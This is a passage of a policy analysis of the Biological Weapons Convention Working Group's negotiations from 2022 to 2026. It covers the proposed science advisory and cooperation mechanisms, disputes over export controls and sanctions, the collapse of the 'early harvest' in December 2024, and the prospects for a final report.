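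This could politicise the body before it had earned any trust. If its first report found that inspectors could rarely tell defensive from offensive work, opponents of inspections would quote it, and supporters would ask who had nominated the experts. Governments might also start choosing nominees for their views on verification. But other subjects carry some of the same risk, since a report on dangerous research would also concern particular countries' laboratories.

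By contrast, the October 2025 draft does not list verification among the science body's functions. The proposed working group on verification would instead consider how new science affects the available methods. A Review Conference could still choose verification as a theme for the scientists, but only by consensus.

### What cooperation means under Article X

Article X provides for exchange for peaceful purposes and requires states parties to carry out the Convention in a way that avoids hampering each other's economic and technological development. Developing countries have long argued that export controls violate this requirement. Exporting countries reply that they must be free to refuse a sale that might help someone make a weapon, which Article III forbids states parties to assist.

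Revill and Garzón Maceda asked nine experts from nine countries for ideas for their 2022 report and found that several of them fundamentally disagreed about what Article X requires. Amanda Moodie of the US National Defense University suggested a voluntary fund, modelled on practice under the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. She also wanted states to report the export licences they had refused so others could see patterns. Lennane considered the failures systemic and proposed a committee to study them.

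In their chapter on export controls, Revill and Garzón Maceda pointed out that a state that objects to a refused export could already ask for consultations under Article V, though they conceded that this was unlikely to satisfy everyone. A refused importer might well get a hearing without a ruling, as Russia did at its consultative meeting in September 2022. Still, the procedure needs no new agreement, and a few well-documented cases would show how often exporters block peaceful work.

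### How the cooperation fund would work

Under the October 2025 draft, a country that wanted to train laboratory staff to detect outbreaks, for example, would send a proposal to the Steering Group. The group's members would stay out of discussions of their own governments' applications. The group would combine the proposals it supported into a programme, which the Advisory Group could approve only as a whole. The draft encourages recipients to pay 10 per cent of a project's cost, or 5 per cent if they are least developed countries or small island states.

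The draft would let the fund accept money from governments, international organisations, foundations and companies. In August 2026 the United States objected to money from any source other than states parties, although the other delegations that spoke favoured a wider pool of donors. CBW Events found the US reasons unclear and thought the objection might reflect a change in national policy. India recalled that the fund was originally to use compulsory contributions and that supporters had accepted voluntary ones to gain consensus. Excluding other donors could reduce those voluntary contributions, and the Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute if the European Union could not.

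Delegations also disagreed about how much influence donors should have. The October draft would let a government or international organisation that provides at least 10 per cent of the fund's target sit in the Steering Group as an observer with the right to speak. Foundations, companies and other private donors would have to provide 20 per cent. If the target were $5 million, a foundation would have to give $1 million for a seat. France and Sweden differed over the donors' role, and India suggested moving donors that are not states parties to the larger Advisory Group. The delegations had not settled either dispute when the session ended.

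### Transfer controls and sanctions

Money for training would not resolve the complaint about refused exports or help a laboratory that cannot buy equipment because of sanctions, which the negotiators call "unilateral coercive measures". Cuba, Iran and Venezuela have protested most strongly against sanctions, particularly American ones.

The Chair at first kept sanctions out of the plenary debate in August 2026 and asked India, later joined by Norway, to seek a compromise. India proposed text for the Advisory Group that drew on earlier Review Conferences and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Delegations argued over whether the text should mention Article X specifically, whether to write "peaceful uses" or "purposes not prohibited", and how much work voluntary reporting would create. On the last day they agreed on a paragraph about transfer restrictions, after rewording it to recall what earlier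 Review Conferences had said, but left one of its sub-paragraphs open.

Because the agreement recalls old language, each side can keep its old interpretation, so it may help the report pass without changing what exporters do. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-governmental organisation, still described transfer controls as deeply contested after the session. The October draft would let states parties bring up obstacles to cooperation in the Advisory Group, but the group could not overturn a refusal. Importers would welcome a stronger body, but exporters would probably not consent to it.

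### UNIDIR's briefings and the August 2026 dialogues

While the states parties negotiated, UNIDIR and the Implementation Support Unit organised briefings that did some of the science mechanism's intended work on a small scale. UNIDIR's *Technical Briefs series on emerging technologies and the Biological Weapons Convention* brings scientists and diplomats together to discuss how biology is combining with artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and quantum science. It is also meant to help the diplomats who run the Working Group's talks on science.

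On 20 August 2026, Revill moderated a discussion of lessons for the Convention from other scientific advisory bodies. The programme, in UNIDIR's *Designing a science and technology advisory mechanism for the BWC* (2026), lists speakers from the International Science Council, the United Nations University, a Chilean university and North Macedonia. The European Union funded the event. That same week, delegations were arguing over whether the EU could contribute to the cooperation fund.

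UNIDIR (2026) summarised lessons from speakers with experience of other bodies. They said a report that openly records dissent can be more useful than one that hides it, which supports the draft's provision for minority views. They also recommended short, accessible briefs, since diplomats make little use of science that nobody has explained to them in plain language, and agreed that the mechanism should only advise. These lessons about running a committee are sensible, but they do not cover what to do when a government instructs its expert to block the report.

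A second dialogue dealt with practical tools. The World Health Organization presented a questionnaire that helps countries find gaps in how they manage biological risks and gives each country a score. VERTIC and King's College London had borrowed a method from nuclear safeguards, in which analysts map the possible routes to a weapon and ask what an outsider could observe along each. They tested the Convention's confidence-building measures against hypothetical weapons programmes and found practical gaps.

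### AI as a subject for the scientists

Two of the tools involved AI. The research organisation RAND has an index that grades AI-enabled biological tools, such as protein-design software, by risk. It is meant to identify the most dangerous capabilities early without restricting everything else. In Hamburg, researchers on the VERIBIO project are training a model to detect when the "fingerprint" of bacteria in an industrial process differs from the expected one, which might mean someone has substituted a strain that makes a harmful agent. The method is meant to protect the company's confidential details, but the work is at an early stage.

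AI therefore matters to the Convention both as a danger and as a possible aid to verification. The Chair opened the August session by citing recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He warned of a gap between such capabilities and governments' ability to understand and control them, but mentioned the opportunities for medicine too. UNIDIR's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) includes AI-enabled risks among the threats that new measures must cover, along with threats to agriculture and materiel.

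The science mechanism could tell governments which AI tools give real help to someone trying to make a weapon. But its design is weak on this subject, because the October draft would recruit the Reporting Committee from universities, research institutions, the biological industry and defence organisations, and does not mention the companies that build the leading AI models. Their staff could join a temporary working group, but the chair could create one only if there was enough money and no state party objected. The yearly report is therefore likely to be the main source of advice on AI, and its quality will depend on whether governments nominate people who know both AI and biology.

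## Adopting measures one at a time or all together

By late 2024 many delegations wanted to set up the science and cooperation mechanisms the following year, without waiting for the rest of the Working Group's recommendations. Ambassador Bencini, who had presided over the 2022 conference, called this an "early harvest". Iran wanted agreement on everything in the mandate before states parties adopted anything, and Russia argued that the mandate required this. According to CBW Events' *Assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII* (2024), even the early harvest combined the two mechanisms because neither was likely to pass without the other.

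### What the mandate requires

The case for waiting rests on paragraph 16 of the United Nations document recording the 2022 decisions. The paragraph begins, "At the completion of its work, the Working Group will adopt a report", and a Review Conference or special conference then considers that report. Since the paragraph refers to a single report at the end of the work, a special conference that met sooner would have nothing to consider.

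Supporters of an early harvest point to paragraphs 18 and 19, which cover the two mechanisms in separate sections of the document. Under each paragraph, the group "will make appropriate recommendations" on a mechanism "to be established". Neither paragraph mentions a report or the other topics. Bencini also reminded delegates in August 2024 that the conference had urged the group to finish "preferably before the end of 2025". The timetable all states parties accepted in March 2023 set aside days for the mechanisms only in 2023 and 2024. In CBW Events, Guthrie took this as a clear sign that delegations expected to settle the basic details by then.

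The conference urged the group to complete all its work early, not just part of it, which weakens Bencini's point about the deadline. On timing, Russia's reading fits paragraph 16 better. But the mandate only requires the group to "address" seven topics, not to propose a new measure on each. A short report could have recommended the two mechanisms and recorded that delegations had not agreed on the rest. The text does not forbid an interim recommendation either. The legal argument mattered less than the consensus rule, which allowed any state that preferred to wait to block early adoption by objecting.

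### The December 2024 session

The Chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, raised the idea at a retreat in Montreux in November 2024. He suggested giving the mechanisms provisional mandates and using their work to inform the other talks, especially those on verification. During the Fifth Session, which opened on 2 December, he circulated a full text with a draft decision and terms of reference for each mechanism, for a special conference to adopt in 2025.

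A simple majority of states parties can call a special conference, but decisions at the conference require consensus. Many delegations were therefore reluctant to call one unless they knew it would succeed. A special conference would also be expensive because it would need most of the committees of a Review Conference.

On 10 December Iran cautioned that "Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed." Meyer issued a new version the next day, and on 12 December a small group negotiated the remaining paragraphs behind closed doors. Delegates expected to work late into the night, but the talks stopped abruptly that evening. Russia had objected that paragraph 16 also governed the mechanisms, which meant that the Working Group had to finish all its work before a special conference could adopt them.

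The next morning Meyer told the full meeting that nobody had anticipated this interpretation. He said that developing countries would suffer most from the delay and that the mechanisms would now, at best, be "born old". He ended by apologizing for having thought the devil was only in the details, when it had found its way into the room. Guthrie called it the most furious speech he had seen in international diplomacy.

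Nearly 40 statements followed, many expressing regret. Bencini rejected the Russian interpretation, and none of Russia's usual allies publicly endorsed it. Delegations customarily do not name a state that objects in private talks, but Belgium asked the state to identify itself. Meyer then closed the session without even a procedural report. Russia said afterwards that it had raised its nameplate before the gavel came down.

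Guthrie distinguished Iran, which had a position on substance, from Russia, which seemed to him to be using procedure to prevent discussion. That is a judgement about Russia's motive, and its interpretation has some basis in the text. Russia's timing is harder to defend, because Meyer had announced his plan weeks earlier.

The breakdown also left the group without a meeting until August and, because Meyer's term was ending, without a chair for 2025. The annual Meeting of States Parties, which has to set the group's meeting dates, convened on 16 December after all three regional groups had declined to nominate a chair. States parties found one that morning and used about 25 of the 1,080 minutes for which they had booked the room and interpreters.

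### "Momentum Lost?"

Revill chose this heading for his account of the session in Lele's *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025). He thought delegations had moved from technical details to "political fine-tuning" by the end of the two weeks. He wrote that "one state" had a different understanding of the mandate, without naming Russia. He warned that the Convention would suffer a "serious setback" if the group failed to regain its momentum.

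He was particularly concerned about verification, the science body's first task under Meyer's roadmap. If states parties had created the body in 2025, it would have had up to two years for this work before the Tenth Review Conference. Under the current draft, the body cannot start until the Review Conference approves it, so that time is lost even if states parties adopt the whole report in 2027.

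It is less certain that an agreement was within reach. CBW Events described the mood before the objection as typical of the last days of a meeting, with some progress but no certainty. Iran had already insisted on a complete package, so it might have blocked the roadmap if Russia had not.

### A binding treaty or an opt-in model

In their December 2024 article, written before the breakdown, Littlewood and Lentzos saw a wider conflict over what arms control agreements should look like. In the traditional model, states negotiate a legally binding treaty with declarations, inspections and an international organisation that works by consensus. In the alternative they describe, each state opts in only to the mechanisms it accepts.

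Revill and UNIDIR identified China, Iran and Russia as the main advocates of the traditional model. Iran considers only a legally binding agreement sufficient, and its main target is sanctions. The United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union tend to prefer gradual improvements, inside or outside the Convention. Many other states would welcome a binding agreement but do not insist on one. Some of these states have worked across the old regional blocs. For example, Georgia, Malawi, Norway and the Philippines submitted a joint paper on cooperation.

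States have a sound reason to hold out for a package, because they may lose their leverage once others have what they want. Ambassador Varma recalls in Lele's volume that India thought it had been a mistake to accept oral promises of fair treatment on transfers in the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations, so it bargained hard on transfers and cooperation in the later protocol negotiations. An early harvest would have met part of this concern by creating the cooperation body at the same time as the science body. But states that wanted binding verification or an end to sanctions would have had to trust that the talks would continue.

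An opt-in model prevents a single government from stopping the others. States already cooperate this way outside the Convention. Since 2016, more than 20 of them have funded over 311 projects, worth more than $1.6 billion, through the Global Partnership, an initiative against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The model suits a voluntary cooperation fund, but it suits verification much less well because a government with a secret weapons programme would stay out. It also doesn't suit the proposed science body, because all states parties would have to help pay for that body.

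Littlewood and Lentzos thought the group could recommend the mechanisms early in 2025, but within weeks Russia's objection had made that very unlikely. They were more accurate about the obstacles, warning that failure would be easier than success and that a few states could prevent a consensus report by insisting on a single binding treaty or by refusing any binding measure.

### Drafting the whole package

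When the group met again in August 2025, Meyer, who had stayed on as Chair, combined the work on all seven topics into one draft. After a short organisational session, the 60 working days that the 2022 conference had allotted ran as follows.

| Session | Dates | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| First | March 2023 | Timetable for the 60 days |
| Second | 7–18 August 2023 | Talks on cooperation, science and the two mechanisms |
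| Third | 4–8 December 2023 | Talks on confidence-building and verification |
| Fourth | 19–23 August 2024 | Talks on assistance after an attack; Bencini urges an early harvest |
| Fifth | 2–13 December 2024 | Russia objects to the Chair's roadmap |
| Sixth | 11–22 August 2025 | First combined draft |
| Seventh | 8–12 December 2025 | About half the text agreed; no final report |
| Eighth | 9–13 February 2026 | Agreed text rises from about 60 to 75 per cent |
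| Ninth | 17–21 August 2026 | Agreed text reaches 93.5 per cent |
| Tenth | 7–11 December 2026 | Last session under the mandate |

The percentages for 2026 include text that delegations had accepted only in informal talks. The Chair marks this text in yellow and text agreed in a formal meeting in green.

The early drafting was slow. In December 2025 the group started with a 29-page draft, had reached only page 21 by Friday evening, and left with 33 pages. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records that Iran repeatedly proposed amendments reflecting positions no other delegation had supported. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that in February a Russian delegate called the negotiation a "first reading" of the text, a description Meyer firmly rejected. On the first day of the August session, delegations declined to confirm some of the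 yellow paragraphs. Meyer asked why they had accepted wording in informal talks that they could not accept formally, and ended the day early.

The longer negotiation produced some results that an early harvest would have postponed. In February, for instance, delegations provisionally agreed on four linked paragraphs about offers of assistance, after a proposal to combine two databases and an information exchange in a single portal. In August they settled the section on confidence-building measures.

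But waiting for all seven topics has not resolved verification, which the draft passes to another working group. In CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023), Guthrie described the 2022 outcome as "consensus by deletion" and "consensus by deferral", and the second phrase also fits this part of the draft. If agreeing to keep talking is enough to satisfy the mandate on verification, states parties could have done that in 2024.

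### Why 93.5 per cent says little

Delegations agree on each paragraph *ad referendum*, which assumes that they will later agree on the whole document. If they don't, no delegation has to stand by what it accepted, so in practice this amounts to Iran's principle that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed.

The figure also measures the amount of text, not its importance. In a draft of 33 pages, the missing 6.5 per cent would fill about two pages. Some of the hardest disputes take up even less space. The United Nations transcript shows that on 21 August delegations approved two paragraphs on the science mechanism but left the words "by consensus" out of the agreement. Those two words could decide whether one government can stop the mechanism from acting.

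Some delegations also want the annual Meeting of States Parties to be able to take decisions about the new bodies, while others would reserve these for Review Conferences. If a Review Conference failed to agree on the members of the science committee, for example, the committee might have to wait five years for the next conference. There is a precedent for letting the annual meeting decide. The 2016 Review Conference could not agree on a work programme, so it passed the task to the 2017 meeting, which agreed on one.

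At the end of August delegations also still disagreed about sanctions, donors to the cooperation fund, wording on geographical and gender balance, and part of the verification text, bringing the total to six open disputes. If the disputes were independent and delegations had an 80 per cent chance of settling each one, they would have about a one in four chance of settling them all. But the disputes are linked, which can help because governments can trade a concession on one for a concession on another. Linking them can also delay agreement on easier points. On the last day, for example, one delegation would not approve a paragraph on cooperation because it needed to "consider everything in its totality".

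CBW Events named Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions, while the vast majority broadly supported the draft's direction. A week before the August session, ministers from the two countries promised closer cooperation in international forums and mentioned the Convention by name. Both countries want to protect the consensus rule. On the last day, Russia asked for brackets around a whole paragraph on the science mechanism because the paragraph's content depended on how the group resolved that issue.

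The United States has held up text as well. In August 2026 it proposed deleting the reference to the Tianjin guidelines for scientists, which it had supported in 2022. China replied that it had already accepted "acknowledge" instead of "endorse" and would make no further concessions. Different governments have benefited from the consensus rule at different times. Guthrie points out that in 2001 it allowed the United States to stop the protocol negotiations, although some delegates wanted to continue.

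### What happens if the report fails

On his last working day in Geneva, 21 August 2026, Bencini told delegates that he was optimistic about an agreement in December. Without one, he said, "the whole process risks imploding" and states parties would be back where they were in 2021, before his own conference reopened the subject of verification. He said he hoped the warning would encourage flexibility, so he had a reason to put it strongly. His fear is still reasonable, given the long silence on verification after 2001, though some of the work would survive a failure, just as Russia still draws on lists from the 1990s.

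Guthrie doubts that the Tenth Review Conference could achieve much after a failure, because many states parties would not want to spend another four years on a process that might produce nothing. States parties could hold their first vote instead, but most governments are wary of setting a precedent that could later leave them in the minority. Even if a vote created a science body, the outvoted states could still refuse to send experts or trust its advice.

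Individual delegates have also begun to talk about moving the work elsewhere. CBW Events considers the obvious choice to be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. States could use it to organise investigations of alleged attacks and the scientific advice these require. The Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so states would not have to balance one mechanism against another, but developing countries would lose a main reason to take part. It also covers only use, so it would be a poor basis for checking whether a laboratory is developing weapons.

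The Tenth Session opened on 7 December 2026 with a video message from António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General. He warned that AI and advances in biotechnology were making biological weapons easier to develop, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The session's outcome was still undecided that day. The Meeting of States Parties, due from 14 to 16 December, is to set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference. Meyer wants that conference to be able to put the group's decisions into effect immediately, because some might otherwise have to wait for the Eleventh, in 2032.
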